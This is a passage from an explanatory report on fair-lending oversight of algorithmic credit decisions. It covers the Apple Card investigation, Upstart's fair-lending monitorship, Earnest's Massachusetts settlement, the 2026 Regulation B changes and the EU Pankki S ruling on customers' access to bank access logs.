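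A similar investigation in New York could still test for disparate impact, but it would now have to rely mainly on state law. It is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's removal of disparate impact from Regulation B, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). In April 2026, DFS reminded the institutions it regulates under the state's banking law that credit decisions with a disparate impact may still be unlawful in New York. Orrick's *NYDFS reiterates companies’ fair lending obligations under state banking laws* (2026) explains that the state's ban on discrimination covers rates and terms as well as refusals.

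### Why customers were not told

The law protected Apple Card customers from discrimination in their credit limits, but did not generally entitle them to the reasons for those limits. According to DFS, lenders had to explain only refusals, not the amount or terms of the credit they granted. Under Regulation B, a lender that offered less credit than an applicant requested did not have to send a notice if the applicant accepted the offer or used the credit, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2020). A customer who used a card with a low limit therefore had no right to a notice.

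Jamie Heinemeier Hansson's case is less clear. She had also asked for a higher limit and been turned down, according to The Washington Post's *Apple Card algorithm sparks gender bias allegations against Goldman Sachs* (2019), and refusing an application for an increase is adverse action. But the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2* suggests that this applies only if the customer followed the lender's procedures for applying, and Goldman's included the six-month wait. She asked within three months of the card's launch, so Goldman could have argued that her request was not an application.

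Under the same comment, a lender that evaluates a consumer's information, decides to decline and tells her so has treated her inquiry as an application. Her right to reasons may therefore have depended on whether the agent assessed her file before turning her down or simply told her to wait. DFS did not address this in its report.

Some complainants had been refused a card altogether, and Goldman did have to give them reasons. DFS did not report how many there were or whether their notices were accurate.

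### What Goldman and Apple changed

Dropping the six-month wait let customers appeal their terms sooner. DFS saw the quick change as evidence that Goldman could have reviewed limits faster from the start. But an appeal is of limited use to a customer who doesn't know the reasons for her limit, because she can't tell which fact to dispute.

The companies also described their criteria on the Apple Card website. They said Goldman considered data such as utility payments, disposable income and credit reports from TransUnion. They advised applicants to build a credit history, pay more than the minimum on their debts and avoid applying for several cards within a short period. The advice was the same for everyone, so a customer could not learn from it whether her debts or her short credit history had limited her credit.

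In June 2020 Apple and Goldman started "Path to Apple Card", a programme that gave selected refused applicants more specific help. It set out steps such as paying off overdue balances or reducing card debt, and anyone who completed them satisfactorily would get a card. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000, or about 7%, had been approved. Nearly a third were on track for approval within weeks, or about 23,000 people if DFS meant a third of everyone enrolled.

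These instructions resemble a counterfactual explanation with an added promise. But the programme was only for applicants whom Goldman had refused and then invited to join. The women whose complaints started the investigation already had cards, so the programme would not have explained their credit limits.

### Whether the regulator's access was enough

The investigation supports the view that a regulator can check a lender without customers seeing the lender's records. Comparing two spouses' credit limits could not show whether Goldman treated women worse than men in general. DFS examined hundreds of thousands of applications and the bank's internal policies, and found no violation. Giving each customer a full explanation would have been a poor substitute for that analysis.

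But the regulator's access could not prevent the problems caused by customers' lack of information. DFS concluded that this lack of information "seemed to produce confusion that could have been mitigated". It also said that a perceived lack of transparency had "undermined consumer trust in fair credit decisions", as quoted in American Banker's *Goldman didn’t discriminate with Apple Card, N.Y. regulator says*. Customers waited 16 months for the findings, and the published report still did not give them their individual reasons.

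The investigation showed that Goldman could explain every decision DFS asked about, so the bank could not easily blame the technology for not giving customers reasons. This contradicted the 2019 criticism by RAND, a research organisation, that the companies relied on a "black box" that could not produce an explanation. Goldman also had to give reasons to applicants it refused, so it probably could have given similar reasons to customers with low limits at little extra cost.

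Privacy was also a poor reason to give Jamie Heinemeier Hansson no explanation. An agent could have told her which factors lowered her limit without revealing anything about her husband. Explaining why his limit was 20 times higher would have been harder, because the answer might have involved his debts or other cards.

Reasons might not have satisfied her, however. When agents mentioned her credit score, she became more suspicious because she knew it was higher than her husband's. Citing "length of credit history" might have had the same effect, since she had had credit for longer than he had. To convince her, Goldman might have needed to name the entries in her file that counted against her. DFS based its conclusion about distrust on complaints and interviews, and did not test whether better explanations would have prevented that distrust.

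Individual reasons would have been most useful for finding mistakes. DFS cited a 2013 Federal Trade Commission study in which 5% of consumers had errors in their credit reports serious enough to raise their borrowing costs. If the same was true of the New York applicants, nearly 20,000 of them had such errors. The regression would not have revealed these errors if they affected men and women equally. Goldman would also still have been following its policy when it relied on the wrong data. But a customer who was told that missed payments had lowered her limit could have spotted the mistake if she had never missed one.

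### Later findings on billing disputes

The CFPB later found failures in how Goldman handled disputes over transactions, but it made no findings on credit limits or discrimination. The law required Goldman to answer customers who reported billing errors, though not those who questioned their credit limits. It had to send a letter confirming the correction or explaining why it disagreed. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024), Goldman failed to send about 145,000 of these letters and about 157,000 acknowledgements on time, or at all.

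The order adds to DFS's account of a rushed launch. Apple could seek $25 million in damages for every 90 days that Goldman delayed the card. Four days before the launch, Goldman's board heard that the disputes system was "not fully ready". Goldman agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings. It had to pay $19.8 million in redress and a $45 million penalty, according to the CFPB's *Goldman Sachs Bank USA* (2024).

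Customers reported problems through an app run by Apple, which failed to pass some disputes on to Goldman. The CFPB's *Apple Inc* (2024) records a $25 million penalty for this and for misleading customers about instalment plans. An investigator who looked only at Goldman's records could have missed the disputes that never reached the bank. The CFPB ended its order against Apple in September 2025.

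The order against Goldman runs until at least October 2029. Goldman must keep all complaints about its administration of the card, and its replies, in their original electronic format and give them to the CFPB on request. The order does not require it to keep the decision logs behind customers' credit limits. Apple (2026) announced in January that Chase would take over as the card's issuer in about two years. Before Goldman transfers any operations that the order covers, it must get the new owner's written agreement to comply with the order.

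## Compliance teams and outside monitors: Upstart and Earnest

The New York regulator could demand Goldman's records, but compliance staff depend on their employer for access, and an outside monitor may depend on a contract. The cases of two other lenders show how much access these reviewers need. Upstart let a monitor test its lending model and publish reports from 2021 to 2024. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleged that Earnest, a student lender, failed to test its models for disparate impact. Some of Earnest's alleged failures would not have shown up in a decision log.

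### What Upstart opened to its monitor

Banks make consumer loans through Upstart's online platform. Its machine-learning model uses applicants' education as well as their credit reports. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, concluded that applicants from colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. In December 2020 Upstart, the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, agreed that the law firm Relman Colfax would monitor the model.

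Under the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020), Upstart had to give the monitor the data and documents it needed for its tests. Upstart did not have to disclose source code or similar technical secrets beyond what the monitor considered reasonably necessary. It paid for the work, up to $1.75 million, whatever the tests found. The monitor promised not to trade Upstart's shares, because default rates and lending results could be inside information.

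The two advocacy groups received the full periodic reports in confidence. The public versions could not include Upstart's specific test results, so readers learned that approval rates for Black applicants fell short of the monitor's standard but not what the rates were.

Before the tests began, Upstart changed its model to group colleges by graduates' incomes instead of students' admission test scores. It also adjusted the incomes so that minority-serving colleges, as a group, equalled the others. If graduates of one such college earned 10% more than the average for minority-serving colleges, the model would treat the college as 10% above the average for all colleges. The monitor tested only the changed model, so nobody can tell from its reports whether these changes helped.

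### How the monitor inferred race

Lenders outside the mortgage market usually don't know their applicants' race. The monitor therefore used estimates that Upstart supplied and also used in its own tests, as Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021) explains. The method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines the applicant's surname with her address:

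P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group) ÷ (sum of this product over all groups)

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white. Her neighbourhood is home to 2 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. Multiplying these figures gives 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so the estimated probability is 0.8 ÷ 1.4, or 57%, that she is Black and 43% that she is white. The monitor counted such an applicant's result in both groups, with a weight of 57% among Black applicants and 43% among white applicants. This weighting can obscure a real difference between the groups.

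Upstart inferred an applicant's sex from their first name if at least 80% of people with that name were of one sex, and took age from the date of birth. The monitor did not test for disparities affecting Native American or multiracial applicants, because BISG is too unreliable for these groups.

### What the monitor tested and found

The model predicts how likely an applicant is to default or to repay early. Upstart's software turns the predictions into an interest rate, and the applicant gets an offer if the rate is within a lender's maximum. The monitor ran its tests on applicants from the first quarter of 2021 and gave them all the same loan amount and term, so that differences in the loans they had requested would not affect the results. To do this, it needed the inputs and a way to get new results from the model, which a list of past approvals and refusals would not have provided.

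The tests followed the three steps of a disparate impact claim. A reviewer asks whether the model disadvantages a protected group, whether it serves a legitimate business need, and whether a less discriminatory model would meet that need too. For approvals, the monitor used the adverse impact ratio:

ratio = approval rate of the protected group ÷ approval rate of the comparison group

If a lender approves 44% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants, the ratio of the two rates is 0.88. The monitor looked for alternatives if the ratio was below 0.90 and chance was unlikely to explain the difference. US employment regulators use a looser rule of thumb of 0.80.

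Unlike the New York regulator in the Apple Card case, the monitor did not adjust for credit score, income or debt. Such adjustments can hide bias in the credit criteria themselves, as in the earlier example of long and short credit files. Relman Colfax argued that other criteria might predict repayment equally well and exclude fewer people. However, an unadjusted gap does not prove discrimination, and the monitor did not treat it as proof.

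Only Black applicants had an approval ratio below 0.90. Women also had lower approval rates than men, but the gap was smaller. Black, Hispanic and female applicants faced somewhat higher interest rates, but the differences were below the monitor's threshold. Upstart called approval gaps for Black applicants "an industry-wide challenge" (National Mortgage News, *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*). That may be true, but Upstart's model could still widen or narrow the gap.

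The monitor also checked whether any input was a close proxy for race, meaning that the input predicted default solely or largely because it was correlated with race. The monitor found none, but it could not check the combinations of inputs that a machine-learning model forms internally. Two inputs that are harmless on their own could together act as a proxy.

### The dispute over a fairer model

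In September 2022 Relman Colfax reported that it had found a model that would likely have been viable and less discriminatory. But Upstart had updated its own model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor instead recommended a method for testing future versions. A compliance team's findings can also become outdated if the lender replaces models faster than the team can test them.

Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, but the two never agreed on how much accuracy a fairer model may lose. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024) describes both positions. Suppose the existing model scores 80.0 on a measure of accuracy, with a range of uncertainty from 79.0 to 81.0, and the alternative scores 79.5:

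| | What it measures | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | whether the alternative falls within the existing model's range | 79.5 is above 79.0, so the alternative is acceptable |
| Upstart | the difference between the two models, with its own uncertainty | a loss of 0.5, give or take 0.2, so the alternative is worse |

Both calculations can be correct. The two models score the same borrowers, so luck in the sample affects both and largely cancels out when Upstart subtracts one model's score from the other's. This makes Upstart's method better at detecting a small loss of accuracy. The monitor wanted to know whether the loss would matter in practice. It found the alternative almost indistinguishable from the existing model at predicting default, but its estimates of the effect on business results were mixed. Upstart replied that its funding depends on lenders and investors who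 are highly sensitive to accuracy.

The monitor's best argument is that if every lender took the strict view, their tests would become "window-dressing". Developers tune the existing model to do as well as possible on the chosen measure, so a fairer alternative will often score slightly lower, and a lender that accepts no loss would rarely adopt one. But the monitor acknowledged that a court might side with Upstart.

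They also differed over how much effort Upstart should put into finding alternatives. Upstart agreed to look for them whenever the ratio was below 0.90, but because of the cost, it planned to use its newest search technique to reduce gaps only when the ratio was below 0.80. It also proposed a programme with lower interest rates in disadvantaged neighbourhoods, which the monitor and the advocacy groups declined to help design. The 2026 amendments to Regulation B have since practically ended such programmes at for-profit lenders, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

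The monitor's wide access let it find a likely improvement, but neither the monitor nor the groups could break the deadlock by forcing Upstart to change the model. If Upstart refused a recommendation, the groups could only end the agreement and regain their right to sue.

### Earnest's alleged failures

Massachusetts had more leverage over Earnest. On 10 July 2025 the state announced a settlement in which Earnest paid $2.5 million and accepted detailed duties to test and document its lending. Earnest denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out both the allegations and the remedies:

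| Allegation | What Earnest must do |
|---|---|
| It did not test its models for disparate impact | Test models and automatic refusal rules every year, and again after events such as a model update |
| Until September 2017, a model counted the average loan default rate at an applicant's college against her | Stop using this rate, and college rankings |
| Until June 2023, it automatically refused applicants without at least a green card | End the rule, and keep a list of all such rules with their thresholds and dates |
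| Until 2018, employees could override the model, with no set practice for recording why | Document employees' credit decisions and control overrides |
| It sent notices with inaccurate or vague reasons | Be able to check every reason on every notice |

The allegation about green cards is less clear than the others, because Regulation B lets lenders consider immigration status. The state objected that Earnest refused applicants who lacked green cards without assessing whether they could repay.

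The notices show why a reviewer may need more than the decision log. Employees who refused an application chose the reasons from a drop-down menu, which at various times lacked some of the educational factors the models used. If the true reason was missing, they picked another. Earnest later used a model to generate reasons, but it sometimes produced none, and an employee then had to work out why the lending model had refused the applicant without being able to see how it reached the decision. The log could contain a plausible reason for every refusal, so a reviewer would have to compare the menu with the models' inputs to discover that some reasons could never appear.

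Other allegations rest on documents about the firm as a whole. Employees had a five-page list of factors to consider but no instructions for weighing them. In internal chats, they discussed individual colleagues' biases. Earnest built its model for new student loans at least in part to replicate earlier refinancing decisions, and an individual applicant's entry would not show that.

The company's rules also required its compliance officer to receive written certification that each new lending criterion complied with its fair lending policy, but the officer never received any. A reviewer who read only the policy would have concluded that the control existed.

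### What Earnest must now keep and report

For each application, Earnest must keep a record of the inputs, the model's prediction, how it used the prediction, the result, any price offered and the later repayment history. It must document its decisions and keep those documents for four years, nearly twice the federal minimum. It must also keep an inventory that lists each model's training algorithm, data, parameters, dates of use and fair lending test results.

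With these records, a reviewer could find the model that was in use on a given day and rerun an old application through it. But if two models were in use that day, the dates would not show which one was used for the application. Earnest would be wise to add the model version to each entry, although the settlement doesn't expressly list it.

Earnest must first review its compliance, correct any problems and report to the Attorney General, and then report annually for three years. The Attorney General can also request raw data on Massachusetts consumers, which is a useful safeguard because Earnest may do the review itself and could leave an inconvenient result out of a summary.

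### SR 26-2: guidance that banks may decline to follow

Earnest must keep its inventory because it signed a settlement. Federal bank regulators describe a similar inventory only in SR 26-2, the non-binding guidance mentioned earlier. The Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it on 17 April 2026 to replace the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7.

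According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, adequate documentation helps a bank keep operations going and track recommendations, responses and exceptions. An effective model inventory contains enough information to understand the models' risks, and sound validation includes documenting the main choices, assumptions and data behind a model. The guidance does not specify any fields for decision logs or a retention period.

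A bank that does not comply with the guidance will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. But the agencies can act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices, so a bank with no model documentation would be taking a risk.

The agencies excluded generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence). The guidance still covers other machine-learning models, including those that only predict default. If a bank used a language model to read applicants' payslips and pass their income to its scorecard, the guidance would apply to the scorecard but not to the language model, even though a misread salary could determine whether an applicant is approved. The agencies expect banks to manage such tools through their own governance. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions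 unanswered* objects that this leaves many concerns for bankers to sort out.

The guidance also does not apply to fixed rules without a statistical basis. Earnest's green-card requirement would probably fall outside it, even though Earnest used the rule to refuse applicants. At the same time, the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models and said the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

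### Why a study of the lender's own logs is not privileged

A lender that looks for discrimination may create evidence against itself. Congress tried to reduce this risk with a self-test privilege, which stops agencies and applicants from obtaining or using the results of certain voluntary tests in ECOA cases. If a test shows a likely violation, the lender must take appropriate corrective action to keep the privilege. *Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* (U.S. Code, 2021) leaves the definition of a self-test to regulation, and the Federal Reserve (1997) limited the term to tests that create new information.

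Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, a self-test must still produce facts that nobody could derive from loan files or other credit records. The standard example is sending fictitious applicants to a branch to see how staff treat them. The official comments exclude "a statistical analysis of data derived from existing loan files". An analysis that infers race with BISG is probably excluded too, because the names and addresses it uses come from those files, although the comments do not discuss the method.

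Suppose the car lender from the earlier examples wants to know whether employees override refusals more often for men than for women with the same score. The privilege can protect the results if the lender sends in matched pairs of testers, but it doesn't cover a search of the lender's decision logs, so a woman who sues can ask for that study. The logs would give a far better answer, though, because they contain every real override rather than a few staged ones.

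The rule therefore gives lenders some reason not to examine their own logs. This incentive is weakened because the logs are not privileged either, and a regulator or plaintiff who obtains them can run the same analysis. But an applicant may never obtain the logs, and the lender may have deleted them by then. A lender that has not done the study also has no study that could be used to prove it knew of a problem.

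A lender can instead commission the study through its lawyers and claim attorney-client privilege, which Regulation B expressly preserves. The privilege may encourage testing, but it also gives the lender a reason to keep the findings from the developers who could fix the model. Upstart's agreement ruled out any privileged relationship with the monitor. Earnest's annual tests are not self-tests either, because a government agency requires them and they can rely on existing files.

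The CFPB could extend the privilege to statistical studies without a new law. Lenders would have one less excuse not to examine their own decisions, but applicants would lose access to evidence that may be hard for them to reproduce. Requiring tests, as Massachusetts did with Earnest, avoids this trade-off.

### The end of federal disparate impact claims under Regulation B

Since July 2026, such a study has posed less legal risk to a lender under federal law. Regulation B used to include a statement that Congress had intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact, to apply to credit. Under the current text, in the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, ECOA does not provide for that test. A lender still may not design or apply a neutral factor as a proxy to intentionally treat a protected group differently.

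The CFPB reasoned that ECOA lacks the language about effects that courts have relied on in other discrimination laws, and that the Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate impact claims. It also cited a 2025 executive order against disparate impact liability. But it acknowledged that committee reports from both houses of Congress supported the old reading. The Senate's 1976 report left courts and agencies free to consider the effects of a lender's practices. A court that gives weight to this history could reject the new rule.

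The CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement before the rule took effect, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The agency would therefore have little interest in the monitor's approval ratios unless they suggested intentional discrimination.

Lenders still have reasons to test, mainly because of state law. Massachusetts alleged that Earnest's use of college default rates violated ECOA and, separately, that it was unfair under the state's consumer protection law. The ECOA claim would be harder to bring today, but the unfairness claim does not depend on it. Gray, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Disparate Impact Lives*, read the settlement as a sign that states would keep pursuing such cases. That is plausible, but Earnest denied liability when it settled, so the settlement is weak evidence of what a court would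 decide. New York also still treats disparate impact in lending as potentially unlawful, and the federal Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims over home loans.

The self-test privilege does not apply in cases brought solely under state law, and it covers only tests designed to check compliance with ECOA. A test designed only to check for disparate impact under state law may therefore no longer qualify, even if it creates new data.

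Acting on the results has also become riskier. The new official comment refers to proxies intended to advantage people as well as to disadvantage them. If a lender removes a factor to raise approvals of Black applicants, a rejected white applicant might argue that the change was discrimination. The lender could better defend the change by showing that the factor added little accuracy or caused the model to overestimate default among Black applicants. A model that overestimates default turns away people who would have repaid, so the lender has a commercial reason to look for this error whatever the law requires.

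### Who inside the lender should see what

Earnest's case supports giving reviewers the whole audit trail, including chats, menus and old refusal rules. If other employees had the same access, they could look up their neighbours' debts, and the marketing department could use refused applicants' files to sell them expensive credit. Files that combine scores, incomes and later defaults would also be valuable to anyone who trades in the lender's shares.

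Showing an applicant's inferred race to the employee deciding the application is particularly risky because Regulation B forbids lenders from considering race in any aspect of a credit transaction, unless another rule allows it. An employee who sees the label "57% Black" may be influenced by it, and the lender will find it hard to prove that she was not. The label may also be wrong, and the applicant never supplied it.

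Separate roles can prevent much of this. SR 26-2 recommends clear responsibilities and warns of conflicts of interest between developers and validators. A car lender might divide access like this:

| Role | Can open | Cannot open |
|---|---|---|
| Employee who decides applications | files assigned to her | inferred race, other applicants' files |
| Model developer | coded inputs, scores and repayments | names and addresses |
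| Fair lending analyst | the same coded data, results and inferred race | names and addresses, unless she gives a reason |
| Marketing employee | totals for large groups | individual files |

The coded data are pseudonymised, meaning the lender has replaced names with codes and keeps the key elsewhere. Because BISG needs the surname and address, a small team would calculate the probabilities first, then remove the names and addresses and pass the data to the analyst. She could calculate approval ratios without knowing who anyone was.

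Pseudonymisation has two weaknesses. A colleague who remembers that a couple with a joint income of $62,000 applied on 3 March may recognise them without the key. And an analyst who receives only the finished race estimates cannot check them, or tell whether applicants' notices matched their entries. The lender therefore needs to let the analyst open a named file when she has a specific reason, and it should record each opening in the access log.

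Such controls slow reviewers down. Upstart and its monitor had to design "cumbersome safeguards", and Relman Colfax found that these made testing much more laborious than a company's internal tests or a regulator's confidential ones. The extra work is a good reason to set up coded data in advance, but it does not justify dropping the safeguards, since most statistical tests do not need names.

Access logs record misuse but do not stop it, and they deter employees only if someone checks them. The lender's own staff may be reluctant to find a colleague at fault, which is one reason a customer might want to know who opened her file.

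## Pankki S: a bank customer asks who looked at his data

In the EU, customers can find out when and why someone looked at their data, but usually not who. The Court of Justice of the European Union established this on 22 June 2023 in case C-579/21, about a Finnish bank that the judgment calls Pankki S. The Court interprets EU law at the request of national courts, which then decide the cases themselves. In the United States, an applicant has no general right to learn who opened her file at the lender.

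### The request and the bank's answer

J.M. was an employee and a customer of the bank. In 2014 he learned that colleagues had opened his customer data several times in November and December 2013. The bank later dismissed him. On 29 May 2018, four days after the GDPR began to apply, he asked for the employees' names and the exact dates and purposes of their access, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023).

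The bank refused to give the names because they were the employees' personal data, but it explained why they had looked at his data. J.M. had advised a customer to whom someone with J.M.'s surname owed money. The bank wanted to know whether J.M. was the debtor and so had a conflict of interest, and the checks ruled this out. Every employee who had looked at the data had given the internal audit department a statement of their reasons.

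The Finnish data protection authority rejected J.M.'s complaint in August 2020 because it regarded such log data as information about the employees, not about him. He then went to the Administrative Court of Eastern Finland, which asked the EU Court how to interpret the right of access.

By then the dispute was mainly about the names of the people who had looked at J.M.'s data. *Conclusions de l'avocat général* (Campos Sánchez-Bordona, 2022), the advocate general's non-binding advice to the Court, notes that J.M. already knew when the lookups had taken place and wanted to clarify why the bank had dismissed him.

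### How the Court reasoned

The Court first held that the GDPR applied to J.M.'s request, although the lookups dated from 2013. It reasoned that the right of access is a procedural right to obtain information, so the date of the request determines whether the GDPR applies. J.M. had made his request after the GDPR became applicable.

The GDPR defines processing as any operation on personal data and gives consultation as an example. An employee who reads a customer's file is therefore processing his data, even if she changes nothing. The customer can obtain the data and certain information about the processing, including its purposes and the recipients of the data.

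Article 15 mentions purposes but not the dates of individual lookups. The Court derived the right to dates from the article's aim, which is to let people check that the processing is lawful. Processing must be lawful when it happens, so the customer needs to know the date. If a bank opened a file to investigate a conflict of interest and closed the investigation on 20 November, a lookup on 15 December would need another explanation.

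Article 15 also entitles the customer to a copy of the data, which the Court understands as a faithful reproduction rather than a general description. It held that a copy of the information in the log may be necessary to tell the customer everything he is entitled to know. The log shows how often employees looked at his data, which helps him test the stated purpose. Forty lookups, for example, would be suspicious if the purpose was to check a surname. Because the Court said only that a copy "may be necessary", a lender could probably send an extract if it left out nothing the customer was entitled to see.

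The customer's right to learn the recipients of his data does not cover employees who act under the bank's authority and on its instructions, because they are not "recipients". Campos Sánchez-Bordona also considered the employees' identities to be their own personal data and not the customer's. The Court, however, accepted that information about who looked could also be the customer's personal data, because it could help him check that the employees had followed instructions. But disclosing the names could infringe the employees' rights. The bank must balance the two interests and, where possible, inform the customer in a way that does not infringe anyone else's rights, but it cannot withhold all information to protect its employees' privacy.

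Under the ruling, a customer has the right to know when and why his data was consulted. He has no right to know the identity of employees who acted under the bank's authority and followed its orders, unless that information is "essential" for him to use his GDPR rights effectively. Even then, the bank must take the employees' rights and freedoms into account. The Court gave no example of when a name would be essential.

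The customer's right is not in principle narrower because a bank holds the data or because the customer also worked there. The context of the request doesn't affect the right either, so an applicant who suspects discrimination could use it to prepare a complaint.

National law can restrict the right, however. Finland's data protection act lets an organisation refuse access if disclosure could hinder the prevention or investigation of crime. A bank that opened a customer's file because it suspected fraud might therefore be able to conceal the lookup from him. He could still ask for the information to go to the data protection authority.

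### Curiosity, a bulk study and automatic re-scoring

Suppose the car-loan applicant from the earlier examples lives in the EU and asks her lender who has used her data. The judgment answers only some of her questions directly:

| Use of her data | Date | Purpose | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee checked her payslips on instructions | yes | yes | only if essential |
| An employee looked out of curiosity | yes | the lender would have to admit it had none (inference) | probably yes (inference) |
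| A compliance analyst studied all applications | probably yes (inference) | yes | only if essential |
| Software re-scored her and nobody read the result | probably yes (inference) | yes | no employee to name |

The Court's limit on disclosing names covers employees who follow their employer's instructions. The Court did not decide whether it also covers employees who disobey them. Campos Sánchez-Bordona thought a disloyal employee could count as a recipient, or even as a separate controller. If she is a recipient, the lender would probably have to name her, because the Court had already held in January 2023 that people can ask who the specific recipients of their data are. The lender could still cite her privacy as a reason not to name her, but that argument is weaker if she broke its rules.

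The applicant may never suspect such a lookup. In a German case, a savings bank employee opened a customer's data several times without authorisation. The bank reported this to the data protection authority but did not tell the customer, because its data protection officer saw no high risk to him, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Personal data protection* (2024). The GDPR requires a bank to tell a customer about a breach only if the risk is likely to be high. The customer in this case found out by chance. If he had made an access request in time, the bank would have had to give him the dates of the lookups.

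The compliance analyst's study is also processing, because its query uses the data in each of the 40,000 applications it reads. Replacing names with codes does not change this if the lender can reverse the codes. But J.M.'s case concerned employees who consulted one customer's data, so it is less clear how much detail the lender must give about a bulk query. The lender could reasonably record the study once, with a list of the applications, and tell each applicant who asks its date and purpose.

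Nobody reads the applicant's data when software re-scores him automatically, but the GDPR's definition of processing includes automated operations, so the lender must state the purpose. The ruling mentions only consultations, but the Court's reason for disclosing dates also applies to re-scoring, because the processing must be lawful when the software calculates the score. The applicant can also ask for the new score. The Court dealt with access to the reasoning behind a score in a later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. If an outside company does the re-scoring, the lender would probably have to name it as a recipient.

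### What the access log must record

The judgment does not specify what an access log must record. The GDPR requires organisations to keep a register of their processing activities, but the register only has to contain general information, such as purposes and categories of data, and not individual lookups. By contrast, an EU directive on data protection in criminal justice, which Campos Sánchez-Bordona cited for comparison, requires logs of the reason, date and time of each consultation and, as far as possible, the identity of the person who carried it out.

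A lender that wants to answer a request like J.M.'s, and to let an authority check the answer, would need fields like these:

| Field | Example | Does the customer get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Application | no. 1047 | yes |
| Date and time | 9 June 2026, 14:20 | the date |
| Purpose | to answer complaint no. 88 | yes |
| Instruction | branch manager, 8 June | not normally |
| Employee or program | staff no. 402 | not normally the employee |
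| Data opened | income and credit report | she can ask for the data themselves |
| Action | viewed, not exported | not settled by the judgment |
| Outside recipient | none | yes |

The purpose needs to be specific, because "customer service" would fit almost any lookup and the applicant could not check it against the date. The employee should also enter the purpose when she opens the file, not months later. An auditor can then compare her entry with the instruction, which she did not write herself.

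Recording the action matters when an employee has misused her access. In the German case, the employee confirmed in writing that she had not copied, kept or passed on the data. A record of exports and printouts would have let the bank check part of her statement, although it would not have shown whether she had photographed the screen.

J.M.'s case continued over how precise the dates had to be. After the EU ruling, the Administrative Court of Eastern Finland decided that the bank should essentially give him the exact times. Finland's Supreme Administrative Court disagreed on 12 June 2025 and held that dates were enough, according to *Landmark Decision for OP Financial Group Following Supreme Administrative Court and EU* by Dittmar & Indrenius, the law firm that represented the bank. The firm argues that disclosing names or exact times would have endangered the security of the bank's internal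 processes and its employees' privacy.

The concern is reasonable where the customer is a former colleague, who might use the exact time to work out who was on duty. But exact times can also reveal what dates alone don't, such as a lookup in the middle of the night. The EU Court's interpretation binds other national courts that face a similar issue (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Every person has the right to know the date of and the*, 2023). The Finnish decision does not bind courts in other countries, so one of them could still order a bank to disclose the times. A lender should record them in any case, because the authority can ask for them.

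The judgment also set no retention period for access logs. J.M. asked about lookups from more than four years earlier, and the bank could still explain them. In the German case, the authority criticised the savings bank for deleting its access logs too soon and asked it to keep them for longer than three months, according to the Council of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-768/21 Land Hessen* (2024).

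If the access log went back only three months, an applicant who asked in October could not learn about a lookup on 9 June. The lender could avoid this by keeping the log for as long as her loan file, but it would also have a longer record of what each employee did at work.

### Whether the customer must take the bank's word

According to the law firm Bird & Bird, J.M. objected that without the names, he had no effective way to check that the bank had acted lawfully. The bank chooses what to tell a customer about why his data was viewed, and he may be unable to tell a false explanation from a true one. The Court replied that a customer who still has doubts can complain to the data protection authority, which can order the bank to provide any information the authority needs.

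J.M. doubted the bank's account of why it had looked at his data, but he did not claim that the employees had acted without instructions. Their names alone would not have shown whether the account was true, although he could have used them to ask his former colleagues. Campos Sánchez-Bordona warned that customers might use such contact to put pressure on bank employees, for example those who monitor transactions for financial crime.

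An authority can also investigate more thoroughly than a customer, because it can compare the names with work assignments, question the employees and read their statements to internal audit. But a customer may recognise the significance of a name when the authority would not. If an applicant's former husband works at the lender, she would see why his name in the log matters. She could tell the authority whom she suspects, and Campos Sánchez-Bordona thought the authority should then decide whether her doubts were strong enough to justify revealing a name.

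The lender could also replace the names with codes, so she could at least see whether one person had opened her file nine times. This seems a sensible compromise in most cases, though in a small branch she might still guess who it was.

The Court's answer works only if the authority investigates properly. The Finnish authority rejected J.M.'s complaint because it did not regard the log data as information about him, and the Court largely disagreed. The German authority decided within six weeks of the customer's complaint. It accepted the savings bank's view that the breach was unlikely to pose a high risk to him and took no corrective action.

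The customer challenged that decision, and the EU Court ruled on 26 September 2024. It held that an authority need not impose a fine or another corrective measure for every breach. The authority can make an exception if, for instance, the bank has already ended the breach and taken steps to prevent another. But it must investigate complaints with due diligence, and courts can fully review its decisions. J.M. took the authority in his own case to court, and the case ended seven years after his request without giving him a right to the names.

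## Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what a scoring company must explain

The Pankki S ruling lets bank customers learn when and why someone looked at their data, but people refused credit by software usually want to know how the software produced that result. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In two cases about credit scores, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has explained which decisions this right covers and what the information must contain.

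### When a score counts as a decision

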